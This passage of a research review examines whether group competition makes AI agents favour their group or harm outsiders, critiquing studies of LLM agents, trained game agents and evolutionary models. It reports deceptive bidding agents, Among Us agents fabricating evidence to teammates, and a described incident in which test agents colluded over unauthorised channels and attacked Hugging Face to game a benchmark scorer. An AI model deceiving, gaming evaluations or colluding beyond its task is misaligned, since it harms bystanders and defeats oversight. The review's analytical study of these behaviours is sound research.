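The simulation can't show that competition creates hostility, because the programmers built the hostility in from the start. They also made opinions fade towards zero when agents did not meet, which helped the groups get along. The simulation is more useful for showing that agents with a strong built-in dislike of outsiders still left them alone most of the time. An attack risked injury, and agents usually had something better to do, such as eating or talking to a friend. Peaceful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents have no hostile disposition. Friendships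 between the groups tended to begin when a lonely agent met an outsider and nobody else was nearby.

### Recent work

A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that used reinforcement learning to train agents in groups, varied how much the groups competed, and measured how agents treated both their own group and outsiders. The closest match, *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), varies competition between groups and measures cooperation within and between them, but the researchers prompted the language models rather than training them for the game.

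*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) compares cooperative and competitive rewards for learning agents. Under competitive rewards, the agents stayed further apart and achieved less. Agents that keep their distance have fewer chances to hurt each other, but also fewer chances to trade or learn from each other. Competition could therefore damage relations with outsiders without producing any attacks.

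Researchers could run the missing experiment by combining Cleanup, played by three teams of two, with Wang and colleagues' tag, which takes 1 point from the attacker and 50 from the target. If each agent's reward is its team's average, tagging an outsider immediately lowers that reward by 0.5. If the reward also subtracts the average of the other four agents, the same tag immediately raises it by 12. After training one population under each rule, the researchers could put both in a game without the subtraction and test whether the second population still tags outsiders more often, and whether it stops as the attacker's penalty increases.

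## Language-model agents placed in groups

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, mostly human writing, and then to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when a program sends it a prompt describing a situation and carries out the action it writes in reply. The agent's memory is usually a log of past events that the program includes in each new prompt.

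Researchers who put these agents into groups usually change only the prompt and the log, not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the agents then favour their group, this shows that they will take sides when the text cues them to, but not what training in team games would do to them. The models' training text also includes accounts of feuds, football fans and very probably Tajfel's experiments on group bias in schoolboys, so the agents may be imitating what it describes.

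Four of five recent studies measured favouritism, for example in whom an agent believes or shares points with. Only one counted hostile acts.

### Rivalry between teams of three

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke tested whether an idea about people also holds for language models. The idea is that people cooperate more when they interact repeatedly and their group competes with others than when only one of these conditions is present.

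Six agents, all running the same model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under the rules in the prompt, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. The prompt called the moves "action a" and "action b" so that the model would not react to the words "cooperate" and "defect". Either player could end a match early. Every five rounds, the model drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it.

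The researchers ran three kinds of tournament, five times each for every model.

| Tournament | Who played whom | Goal stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Everyone, in 15 matches, without teams | Highest personal score |
| Group competition | Only members of the other team, in 9 matches | Highest group score |
| Both | Everyone, in 15 matches, in two teams of three | Highest group and personal score |

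They used three small models that anyone can download. The next table shows how often agents cooperated, as a share of all moves.

| Model | Repetition | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined tournament. The gain came mainly from matches between teammates, which no other tournament had. These made up 6 of the 15 matches, enough to raise the average even if the agents treated outsiders no differently. If all matches were equally long, Phi4's agents could have cooperated with outsiders in 13 per cent of moves, the same rate as under group competition, and with teammates in 88 per cent, and still reached 43 per cent overall.

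The stated goal also changed between tournaments. An agent whose goal is the highest personal score competes with all five other players. Once the group's score counts too, it has a reason to cooperate with teammates. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so cooperating raises the team's total whatever the teammate does. The agents may therefore have been following instructions competently, without any loyalty to teammates. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the researchers would have needed to keep the goal fixed and vary only whether a second team was present.

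The payoffs in the paper's table don't match those in its prompt either. In the table, two defectors get 0 each, and a player who cooperates while the other defects loses 1. A sample match record uses the prompt's numbers, so the agents probably saw those. If all three tournaments used the same prompt, the mismatch can't explain the differences between them. But it does affect the incentive to cooperate, because moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains each player 2 points in the prompt and 3 in the table.

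Tonini and Galke hid the opponent's name and team in the first round of each match. In the combined tournament, Qwen3 cooperated in 39 per cent of these first rounds and Phi4 in 43 per cent, compared with 29 per cent or less in the other two tournaments. So some of the extra cooperation probably reached outsiders. Cooperating could also have been sensible, since two of an agent's five opponents in the combined tournament were teammates, while none were under group competition.

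Cogito was most cooperative under group competition, when it played only outsiders. It did worst on questions about the rules and its opponents' behaviour, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it didn't understand the game. If so, its cooperation is weak evidence of goodwill, like the cooperation of Radke's team-focused agents.

None of this measures hostility. Defecting against an outsider takes points from the outsider, but it also earns points for the defector.

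### Points for a label

Wang and colleagues removed that incentive in their version of Tajfel's experiment. An agent divided points between two others, and its choice gave it no points. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old.

Each agent chose one of 13 columns, and each column listed a payoff for each of two recipients. Column 7 treated them equally or almost equally, and lower columns favoured the recipient from the agent's own group. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average choice was between 6.5 and 6.9. The table shows the average choice when the recipients came from different groups. The researchers used three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much an outsider lost for each point the agent's own group gained.

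| Outsider's loss per point gained | Other group also agents | Other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favoured their own group under all three sets of payoffs, and the bias grew over repeated trials. They also accepted some harm to outsiders. In the set where outsiders lost most, for example, column 4 gives 6 points to the agent's own side and takes 9 from the outsider. But an agent could only take points from an outsider by giving some to its own side, so the study did not test whether agents would harm outsiders without benefiting their own group.

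The pattern across the three sets suggests that the agents were not mainly trying to harm outsiders. Compared with column 7, the most extreme choice left an outsider 21 points worse off in the first set and 12 points worse off in the last. An agent that mainly wanted outsiders to lose would have shown the most favouritism in the first set, but these agents showed the least there and the most where favouritism did the outsider less harm.

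In that last set, favouritism also raised the total. Column 1 gives the two recipients 5 points between them, while column 7, in the middle, takes 2 points from each. An agent that cared equally about everyone would therefore prefer either extreme to the middle, and would need only a slight preference for its own side to choose column 1. One agent that chose column 1 wrote that it wanted to support its own group member the most. This explanation may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but it is more consistent with wanting to help a group member than with wanting to harm an outsider.

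### Humans as the other group

When Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism disappeared. The agents chose columns close to the middle, as they did when both recipients belonged to the same group. Agents in the ordinary version of the experiment therefore treated human outsiders as favourably as members of their own group.

The researchers attribute this to a habit of taking sides, absorbed from human writing, and a separate learned norm of treating people fairly, which restrains that habit when an agent believes it is dealing with a person. In further tests, agents that came to doubt a real person was involved again showed bias against recipients described as human. Protecting the agents' stored beliefs about identity largely prevented this.

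The experiment may show how GPT-4o mini portrays a schoolchild choosing between pupils, rather than how an AI system treats other AI systems, because the prompts addressed each agent as a numbered student and gave it the profile of a boarding-school pupil. The agent that chose column 1 called the recipient from its own group "my classmate". Telling such an agent that the other pupils are human may do more than change the kind of outsider, because it also draws attention to the agent not being human.

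The result still shows that favouritism can depend heavily on how a model represents an outsider, and that a model may not treat all outsiders alike. To learn how a game-trained agent would treat human bystanders, experimenters would have to test it with humans or with characters it identifies as human.

### When sharing has a price

The GPT-4o mini agents gave up nothing by favouring their group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) argues that the same is true of the agents in every published study that repeats Tajfel's experiment with language models, and that this distorts the results.

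Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between one member of its own group and one outsider, and the program added the choices to the logs of the agents involved. Afterwards, each agent made a series of separate decisions. In one version, it had to divide all 10 points between two others, while in a second version it could keep as many as it liked.

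Favouritism here means the points given to the agent's own side minus the points given to the outsider. By comparing decisions that differed in one respect, Chen separated two influences:

- The label effect is the favouritism that appears when an agent with no history sees which group each recipient belongs to.
- The history effect is the extra favouritism that appears when the agent can also see the log of the ten rounds.

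Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models, including the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
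| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents gave up nothing by sharing, a label alone produced strong favouritism in most models. GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to its own side, so history could add almost nothing. When agents could keep points, the label effect shrank in all twelve OpenAI models that had shown a large one, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. History was then the main influence on 13 of the 15 models.

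When agents could not keep points, the results also depended on the wording of the prompt, which included the phrase "you receive nothing either way". In a test without any history, more than half the answers gave all 10 points to one recipient. Deleting the sentence with that phrase cut this share to a quarter, and letting agents keep points cut it to zero. Chen concludes that choosing between two labels with nothing to lose encourages a model to act out group membership. Wang and colleagues' prompt contained a similar sentence, so part of the bias they found may have the same source.

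A weakness of Chen's measure is that it counts points, so it depends on how many an agent gives away as well as on how it splits them. An agent that always gives two-thirds of what it shares to its own side has a favouritism of 1 if it shares 3 points and 3 if it shares 9. In the costly version, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points, while agents with a history kept at most 2.8 on nearly every model. Some of the drop in the label effect and some of the rise in the history effect may therefore come from changes in how much agents gave away. A rough calculation for GPT-4.1 mini suggests that the split changed too, with its own group's share of the points given away rising from around 70 per cent to at least 78.

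Seeing the history also affected how agents treated strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers who had never played with anyone, one with each group's label. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents favoured the newcomer with their own group's label more strongly when they could see the history. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar players new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15. So the agents could apply what they had seen only if they recognised a player or could see its group label.

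The size of the effect is less certain on weaker models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect. On nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings that Chen tried.

All these figures measure favouritism in giving, not hostility, because an outsider might receive no points but could never lose any. Chen let agents spend a point to display their group's badge or disavow a disgraced member. Letting them spend a point to take 3 from an outsider would have tested for hostility.

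### Agents that copy what they have seen

Chen tested what the agents had learned from the ten rounds by replacing the real log with four invented histories. In the polarised history, each group favoured itself. In the equal one, everyone split the points evenly. In the reversed one, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The fourth was polarised overall, but the groupmate now up for points had always been stingy to the agent, while the outsider had always been generous.

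The next table shows favouritism in the costly version after each history. A negative number means that the agent gave more to the outsider.

| Model | Polarised | Equal | Reversed | Generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
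| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism nearly disappeared in every model when the two groups had equal histories, and every model favoured the outsider when the histories were reversed. An agent with a fixed preference for its own group would not respond this way, nor would one that had merely memorised the usual result of Tajfel's experiment. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

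In the real rounds, GPT-6 Astra split the points 5 and 5 in 590 of 592 replies, but when given a polarised history it favoured its group by 5.6 points. It favoured its group by 5.0 points when the history showed only what others had done, and hardly at all when the history showed only its own choices. Chen's explanation for the equal splits is that Astra starts by sharing equally, sees other copies of itself doing the same, and carries on. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own side.

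Chen describes the agents as conforming to their group's behaviour, but they may also have been reciprocating it. In a polarised history, an agent's own group has treated it better than outsiders have, so favouring that group both follows its custom and returns its kindness. When Chen offered agents a free move to a richer group, hardly any accepted, and the poorer agents explained that members of their own group had consistently returned their support. If the agents were reciprocating, expecting similar treatment from strangers with the same label would be a guess about how those strangers behave.

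On either explanation, the agents' behaviour towards outsiders depends on what they have recently seen, so arranging a fair start could help. Agents might also copy hostility if they saw enough of it, although Chen didn't test this. The log of a zero-sum match is full of teammates helping one another and attacking opponents, and a conformist agent that carried this log into a new setting could treat strangers badly without any training.

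Being attacked did not consistently make agents more loyal across models. In another of Chen's invented histories, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Afterwards, GPT-4o favoured its own side by 2.4 points more than before, and GPT-5.1 by 2.0 points less. When a neutral third group was available, every GPT-4o and Astra agent gave up 3 of its 10 points to leave, and most of the agents that left joined the neutral group, whichever model they ran on. The agents had no way to strike back, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred revenge.

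Agents' loyalty also changed with their group label. After changing groups, agents divided points between a stranger from the old group and one from the new, and on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models they favoured the stranger from the new group. In this respect they resemble the game-playing agents that trained in shuffled teams.

### Believing those who seem similar

Groups can also affect whose word an agent accepts. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a short description of a person to play, then showed it two other agents' answers to a multiple-choice question. The researchers called the agent with a similar description in-group and the one with a different description out-group, although nobody had told the agents that they belonged to groups.

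When two other agents both gave wrong answers, an agent more often adopted the answer from the one more similar to itself. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions, the gap between the two adoption rates for GPT-4o was 4.3 percentage points when the other agents were almost equally similar to it, and 20.8 points when their similarity differed most. The gap grew from 1.0 to 20.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 35.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

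The researchers also varied which agent was right. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions, in per cent.

| Answers shown | Smallest difference in similarity | Largest difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 60.5 | 52.8 |
| Only the less similar agent right | 71.9 | 58.0 |
| Only the more similar agent right | 72.9 | 87.0 |

When the difference in similarity was largest, a correct answer from the similar agent raised accuracy by 34 points, compared with 5 points for one from the different agent. Hiding the descriptions brought the bias close to zero. An instruction to judge answers on their merits also reduced the bias substantially and worked better than two more elaborate methods.

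Much of the agents' error came from trusting any adviser, similar or not. In a version of the experiment with a single adviser, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3 per cent of the time when the adviser was similar and 30.8 per cent when it was not. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5 and 72.6 per cent.

Lei and colleagues describe the bias as loyalty overriding facts, but their descriptions of people also indicate expertise. In their sample prompt, the agent plays a software engineer who values evidence. The similar adviser is a data scientist, and the different one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a technical question, trusting the data scientist is reasonable. The bias was stronger in subjects that GPT-4o found harder, but when unsure it may have relied more on either group loyalty or apparent expertise. Testing an agent that plays the artist would help to settle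 this, because if it trusted another artist over the data scientist about physics, expertise could not be the reason.

The study measured whom agents believed, not whether they would harm anyone. An agent that discounts what outsiders tell it could still hurt them by accident. For example, it might ignore a bystander's warning that a road is closed for repairs and drive into the workers.

### Threats and hostile acts in a simulated town

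In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) counted hostile acts by 25 agents with different personalities that lived in a virtual town for three simulated days. The researchers divided the agents into two arbitrary groups and let them make plans, move around and talk to whomever they met.

Throughout the simulation, the program inserted statements about threats into each agent's perceptions and memory. Some described a realistic threat, meaning danger to safety or resources (for example, "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B"). Others described a symbolic threat to the agent's values or traditions. The researchers ran the simulation with both threats, with each one alone, and with neither.

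Agents committed more hostile acts against the other group when threatened. In the researchers' statistical model, a one-unit increase in realistic threat was associated with about 39 per cent more hostile acts per hour, and a one-unit increase in symbolic threat with about 17 per cent more. Adding a symbolic threat to a realistic one made almost no difference. Hostility peaked early and then tended to decline.

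These results show that a language model will readily act out harm to outsiders when its prompt supplies a reason, but not that belonging to a group is reason enough. The main comparison doesn't show what group labels alone would have done, because the statements inserted in the condition without threats reassured the agents that the other group wasn't dangerous. The agents may also have been acting in self-defence, which isn't hostility in the strict sense.

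The stronger effect of realistic threats fits what happened in Baker's Oasis, where two agents shut out a third when there was food for only two. In both cases, agents did harm when they seemed likely to lose something they needed. But Baker's agents learned of the scarcity by going hungry, while the agents in the town only read that they felt threatened.

Abdurahman and colleagues also told the model to respond to encounters with outsiders in either a hostile or a non-hostile way, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity between the two. When they added this difference to the model's activity as it responded to new encounters, the average hostility of its responses rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Subtracting the difference lowered the average slightly, to 1.40. Adding the patterns associated with either kind of threat also increased hostility, but much less.

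The researchers had therefore found a pattern that could make the model act in a hostile way. But they found it by asking for hostile responses, so it may represent how to play a hostile character, which a model can do without being disposed to hurt outsiders. Applying the method to an agent before and after competitive training could reveal more. If the pattern became more active when the trained agent met a harmless stranger, this would be some evidence that the agent's disposition had changed.

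Peaceful contact between the groups was followed by less hostility in the next hour, even though the agents kept reading that they were under threat. The threats did not change how often these meetings happened. Contact arose as agents went about their day and was not randomly assigned, so some other cause could have made certain hours both friendlier and calmer. The statistical model accounted for differences between agents and for hostility in the previous hour, which rules out the simplest versions of this explanation.

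## Language models trained through competition

Prompts and histories can make a language model favour its group, but the effect is lost when the agent gets a new prompt and an empty log. Competition can have a more lasting effect if developers use the results to adjust the model's weights, as they did with the Dota 2 and capture-the-flag agents. An agent can also rewrite its own instructions after a contest and use the new version in the next one.

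### Skills learned in two-player games

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, through self-play in two-player games without teams. The players competed in noughts and crosses and in a simplified form of poker. In the third game, a small version of the card game Hanabi, they cooperated by giving each other hints, and both earned a point for each card that either of them played correctly. The researchers trained one model on each game and a fourth, the generalist, on all three.

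They then tested the models on maths and general-knowledge questions in two multi-agent systems. In one, the agents argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In the other, they work on an answer together. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Games used in training | Debate | Working together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Noughts and crosses | 75.01 | 80.15 |
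| Poker | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Training on any of the games helped in both systems. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for working together. The averages give some support to the first claim, because both models trained on competitive games did better in debate than the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game. They don't support the second, because the Hanabi model only tied with the poker model at working together. The differences are also small. One benchmark, a maths competition, has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the average by about half a point.

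Competitive training didn't stop the models from cooperating in Hanabi either. The model trained only on noughts and crosses scored 50.5 when it played the small version of Hanabi with a copy of itself, compared with 55.6 for the model trained on that game.

The choice of opponent mattered more. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on poker against a fixed expert instead of against itself, it scored zero at the cooperative game Hanabi. It also scored zero at noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a more complicated form of poker. The model had lost the ability to play almost anything except the game it trained on, so its Hanabi score is not strong evidence that competition made it less willing to cooperate.

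The model trained on noughts and crosses took up a competitive role in debate. Assigned the negative side, it wrote that it should look for an alternative solution and convince the judge. But the debate's rules assign that role to the negative side, so this is weak evidence of a competitive tendency.

*MARSHAL* shows that skills learned in competition can help a model in quite different tasks. The tests couldn't show whether the model's attitude to others changed, because no agent could give up anything to help or harm another. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses self-play on cooperative and competitive tasks, again with two agents and no teams.

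### Bidders that learned to lie more

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two rival agents bid for a client's contract and could gain by misleading others. Each had accurate information about its own abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client saw only the bidders' claims. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that had access to the facts and counted false claims.

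There were no teams, and the models' weights never changed. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened, drew a lesson and rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once. The next table shows the results, in percentages, when the prompt did not mention deception and the agents could revise their instructions freely.

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Turns with deception, before | Turns with deception, after |
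|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 44 | 52 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 32 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 48 | 64 | 78 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 40 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 36 | 54 | 70 |

All six models won more contracts and deceived in a larger share of turns. Revising their instructions once increased deception almost as much as permission to deceive did. GPT-5 deceived in 78 per cent of turns after revising its instructions, the same share as when the prompt explicitly allowed deception and it had not yet made any revision.

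Much of the deception that Ying and colleagues describe as emerging spontaneously from competition was present from the start. Before any revision, the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. Revision strengthened a tendency to deceive that the bidding contest had already elicited.

It's also unclear how much the extra lies contributed to the extra wins, since the new instructions could have improved the bids in other ways. Agents told to revise towards honesty often won too, and Gemini won every contract. But these agents weren't especially honest. Gemini and Kimi still deceived in about 40 per cent of turns and made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition it counts false claims.

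The agents generally knew they were being deceptive. When they revised freely, Gemini's reflections showed it choosing to deceive in 80 per cent of turns. The agents recognised every deception that the auditor had identified. Agents told to become more deceptive were less candid, with Gemini and Qwen acknowledging only about 70 per cent of their deceptions.

To test whether the strategies transferred, the researchers took instructions refined in one scenario and used them in nine others. Unrevised agents won between 11 and 22 per cent of these contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after revising towards deception, while Qwen won 67 per cent, equivalent to six out of nine, after revising towards honesty. All nine were bidding contests, so the test shows that a strategy for lying to one client works on another, but not that an agent would lie when it had nothing to gain.

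The client in this experiment is almost a bystander. It competes with neither bidder, but it is harmed if it hires one that can't do the work. But we can't infer hostility from the lies, because they may have won the bidder a contract, just as robbing the trader won loot. A better test would let a bidder mislead a client who had already signed with someone else, when lying would leave the bidder worse off and couldn't help it win a later contract.

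### Opposed groups with hidden members

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) created two opposed groups. On a simplified map of New York, 150 Blue agents tried to reach their destinations without passing certain billboards. 100 Red agents tried to talk them into passing the billboards, which earned advertising revenue. Agents didn't know who belonged to which group.

The groups' aims conflicted, but the game was not strictly zero-sum. A Blue agent could pass a billboard and still reach its destination, so both sides could get part of what they wanted.

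All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B. Over ten rounds, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable and adjusted the models' weights to make desirable behaviour more likely. They used different training settings for Blue and Red. The share of Blue agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0 per cent before training to 57.3 per cent after the tenth round. Blue agents were best at avoiding billboards in the eighth round, but 70.7 per cent of them still passed at least one.

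Blue agents refused more than 90 per cent of Red suggestions to go straight to a billboard, both before and after training. But 84.6 per cent of the Blue agents that at first rejected a bad suggestion later gave in or went astray. Of those that met a Red agent once, 56.6 per cent passed a billboard, compared with 94.8 per cent of those that had several such meetings. Repeated persuasion may explain the difference, but an agent that is already lost also has more time to meet Red agents.

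Later versions of the Blue agents followed more of the advice from other Blue agents. Sinha and colleagues call this selective cooperation, and it looks like the beginning of in-group favouritism. But the measure counts only Blue advice that leads to safe places and Red advice that leads to billboards. A Blue agent that had only learned to avoid billboards would seem to trust its own side, even if it ignored who was speaking. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have had Red agents recommend safe places and Blue agents recommend billboards.

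Because group membership was hidden, Blue agents had to judge others by what they said and did, as in Baker's experiments with uncertain friendships. This setting is therefore less likely to teach hostility based on group labels alone. But the measures cover only whose advice Blue agents took, not whether they would give up anything to harm a Red agent. Red agents misled Blue agents for revenue, so their behaviour isn't evidence of hostility either.

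Sinha and colleagues tested each new version in the same simulated city, without bystanders. They acknowledge that the agents may have memorised parts of the map. They also can't say how much of the improvement came from their training method, because a larger model generated some of the training examples.

### A team game played in words

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that most closely matches OpenAI Five's. It uses a version of Among Us in which four crewmates try to finish tasks while one imposter secretly kills them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss what they have seen and vote to eject someone. The crewmates win if they finish the tasks or eject the imposter. Each crewmate gets 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a defeat, so this is a team zero-sum game,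 even though one team has a single member.

Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained crewmates to predict who the imposter was, and rewarded a crewmate when its message made other crewmates more confident of the right answer. They rewarded imposters for making crewmates less confident of it. Crewmates with the full training won about twice as often as those rewarded only for winning and completing tasks. They still won between 51 and 56 per cent of games after imposters had trained specifically to beat them.

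When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on strange ways of spotting an outsider. In some runs they stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke, and in others they waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These conventions worked almost perfectly at first, because only the imposter broke them. But the silent crewmates would also have voted out a harmless newcomer who said hello.

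The researchers fixed this by preventing one crewmate from learning. That crewmate didn't adopt the convention, so the others could no longer assume that anyone who behaved differently was the enemy. Changing teammates may have protected the capture-the-flag agents in a similar way, because they also trained with teammates who did not all behave alike.

The trained crewmates also lied to their own side, sometimes inventing evidence against the imposter because it persuaded the others to vote correctly. Their reward depended on what teammates came to believe about the imposter, not on whether the message was true. An agent can therefore work for its team's victory while deceiving its teammates. Sarkar and colleagues warn that this behaviour could be dangerous outside the game.

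They tested the crewmates on different maps and with different numbers of players, and the results broadly held up, but every player still belonged to one of the two teams. The crewmates that learned also had the same kind of non-learning partner in training and in the main test, so the experiment gives little evidence about how they would treat unfamiliar teammates.

### The missing test

A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trained language models in team-against-team games and then tested them with bystanders or new kinds of partner. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is not an exception, despite its title. Its "teams" are made up of successive versions of one model. One team writes answers, and the other learns to distinguish them from the answers in a training set. The researchers then test the model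 on general benchmarks, which include no outsiders.

A researcher could make a small change to Sarkar and colleagues' game by adding a repair worker who can neither kill nor vote, and telling every player that the worker is harmless. Voting to eject the worker would waste a chance to remove the imposter. The researcher could then compare models trained in the team game with copies trained on the same map and tasks but without an imposter. If the team-game models voted against the worker more often, competition would be a likely cause. The researcher would still need to check whether the models understood that the worker was harmless, since a habit of voting against anyone unusual could produce the same result.

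### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although the agents that recruited them often chose ones with little left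 to lose. This behaviour can't be attributed to team-against-team training, although it resembles loyalty to a group combined with harm to a bystander. The agents shared a goal and had no rival team, and they attacked Hugging Face because they expected to learn something useful. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and its report contains no evidence that the agents had trained in team-against-team games. According to OpenAI's account in the report, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so they may have learned to work together there, without any opposing team.

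## Evolutionary models in which group conflict favours loyalty and hostility

Natural selection favours traits that help their carriers leave more offspring, so it is hard to explain why people risk their lives fighting for their group. Those who stay at home share in any victory and are more likely to survive it. Darwin thought war might be part of the answer, since groups with many helpful members would tend to defeat groups with few. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a computer model of a version of this idea to ask whether altruism (helping one's own group at a cost to oneself) and parochialism (hostility to other groups) could spread together, even though each would die out alone. If so, competition between groups could make hostility a lasting trait and not just a tactic.

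### Four types of forager

Each simulated person inherits two traits, one for altruism and one for parochialism, which combine into four types.

| Type | Contributes to the group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |

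Parochial non-altruists are hostile to outsiders but won't risk death for their group, so only parochial altruists fight. Children inherit altruism and parochialism separately, so the rules of inheritance don't link loyalty to hostility. For example, a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist are equally likely to have a child with any of the four combinations of these traits.

The population has 20 groups of 26 adults each. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce 0.02, which the whole group shares equally. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so helping leaves them about 0.009 worse off. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, up to a total of 0.026. Parochials miss out on this gain, which can be nearly three times what an altruist loses.

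Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. Every group meets another. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If both groups are 80 per cent tolerant, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 per cent.
2. A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the gap between the groups' shares of fighters. Groups with 70 and 40 per cent fighters go to war 30 per cent of the time, and evenly matched groups never do.
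3. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. The group with more fighters either wins or draws, and a bigger advantage makes a win more likely. If it wins, a further share of the losing group dies, fighters and non-fighters alike. That share is 2.5 times the gap in fighters.
4. The winners' children take the places of the dead in both groups.
5. People then earn their payoffs from helping and from peaceful contact, and those who earn more have more children. A quarter of the new generation moves to a random group, and 0.5 per cent get a random type instead of an inherited one.

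### When a fighter's trait spreads

A hypothetical war between two groups of 100 shows how a trait can become more common even if it puts the individuals who have it at a disadvantage. North has 70 fighters and South has 40, so fighters make up 55 per cent of the combined population. For simplicity, suppose each child copies one parent exactly.

North wins but loses about 10 fighters, so fighters fall from 70 to 67 per cent of the group. South loses about 6 fighters in the battle and then three-quarters of everyone left, since 2.5 times a gap of 30 points is 75 per cent. About 24 southerners survive. North's children fill the empty places, and two-thirds of those children are fighters. Fighters then make up 63 per cent of the 200 people, even though their share of the winning group fell.

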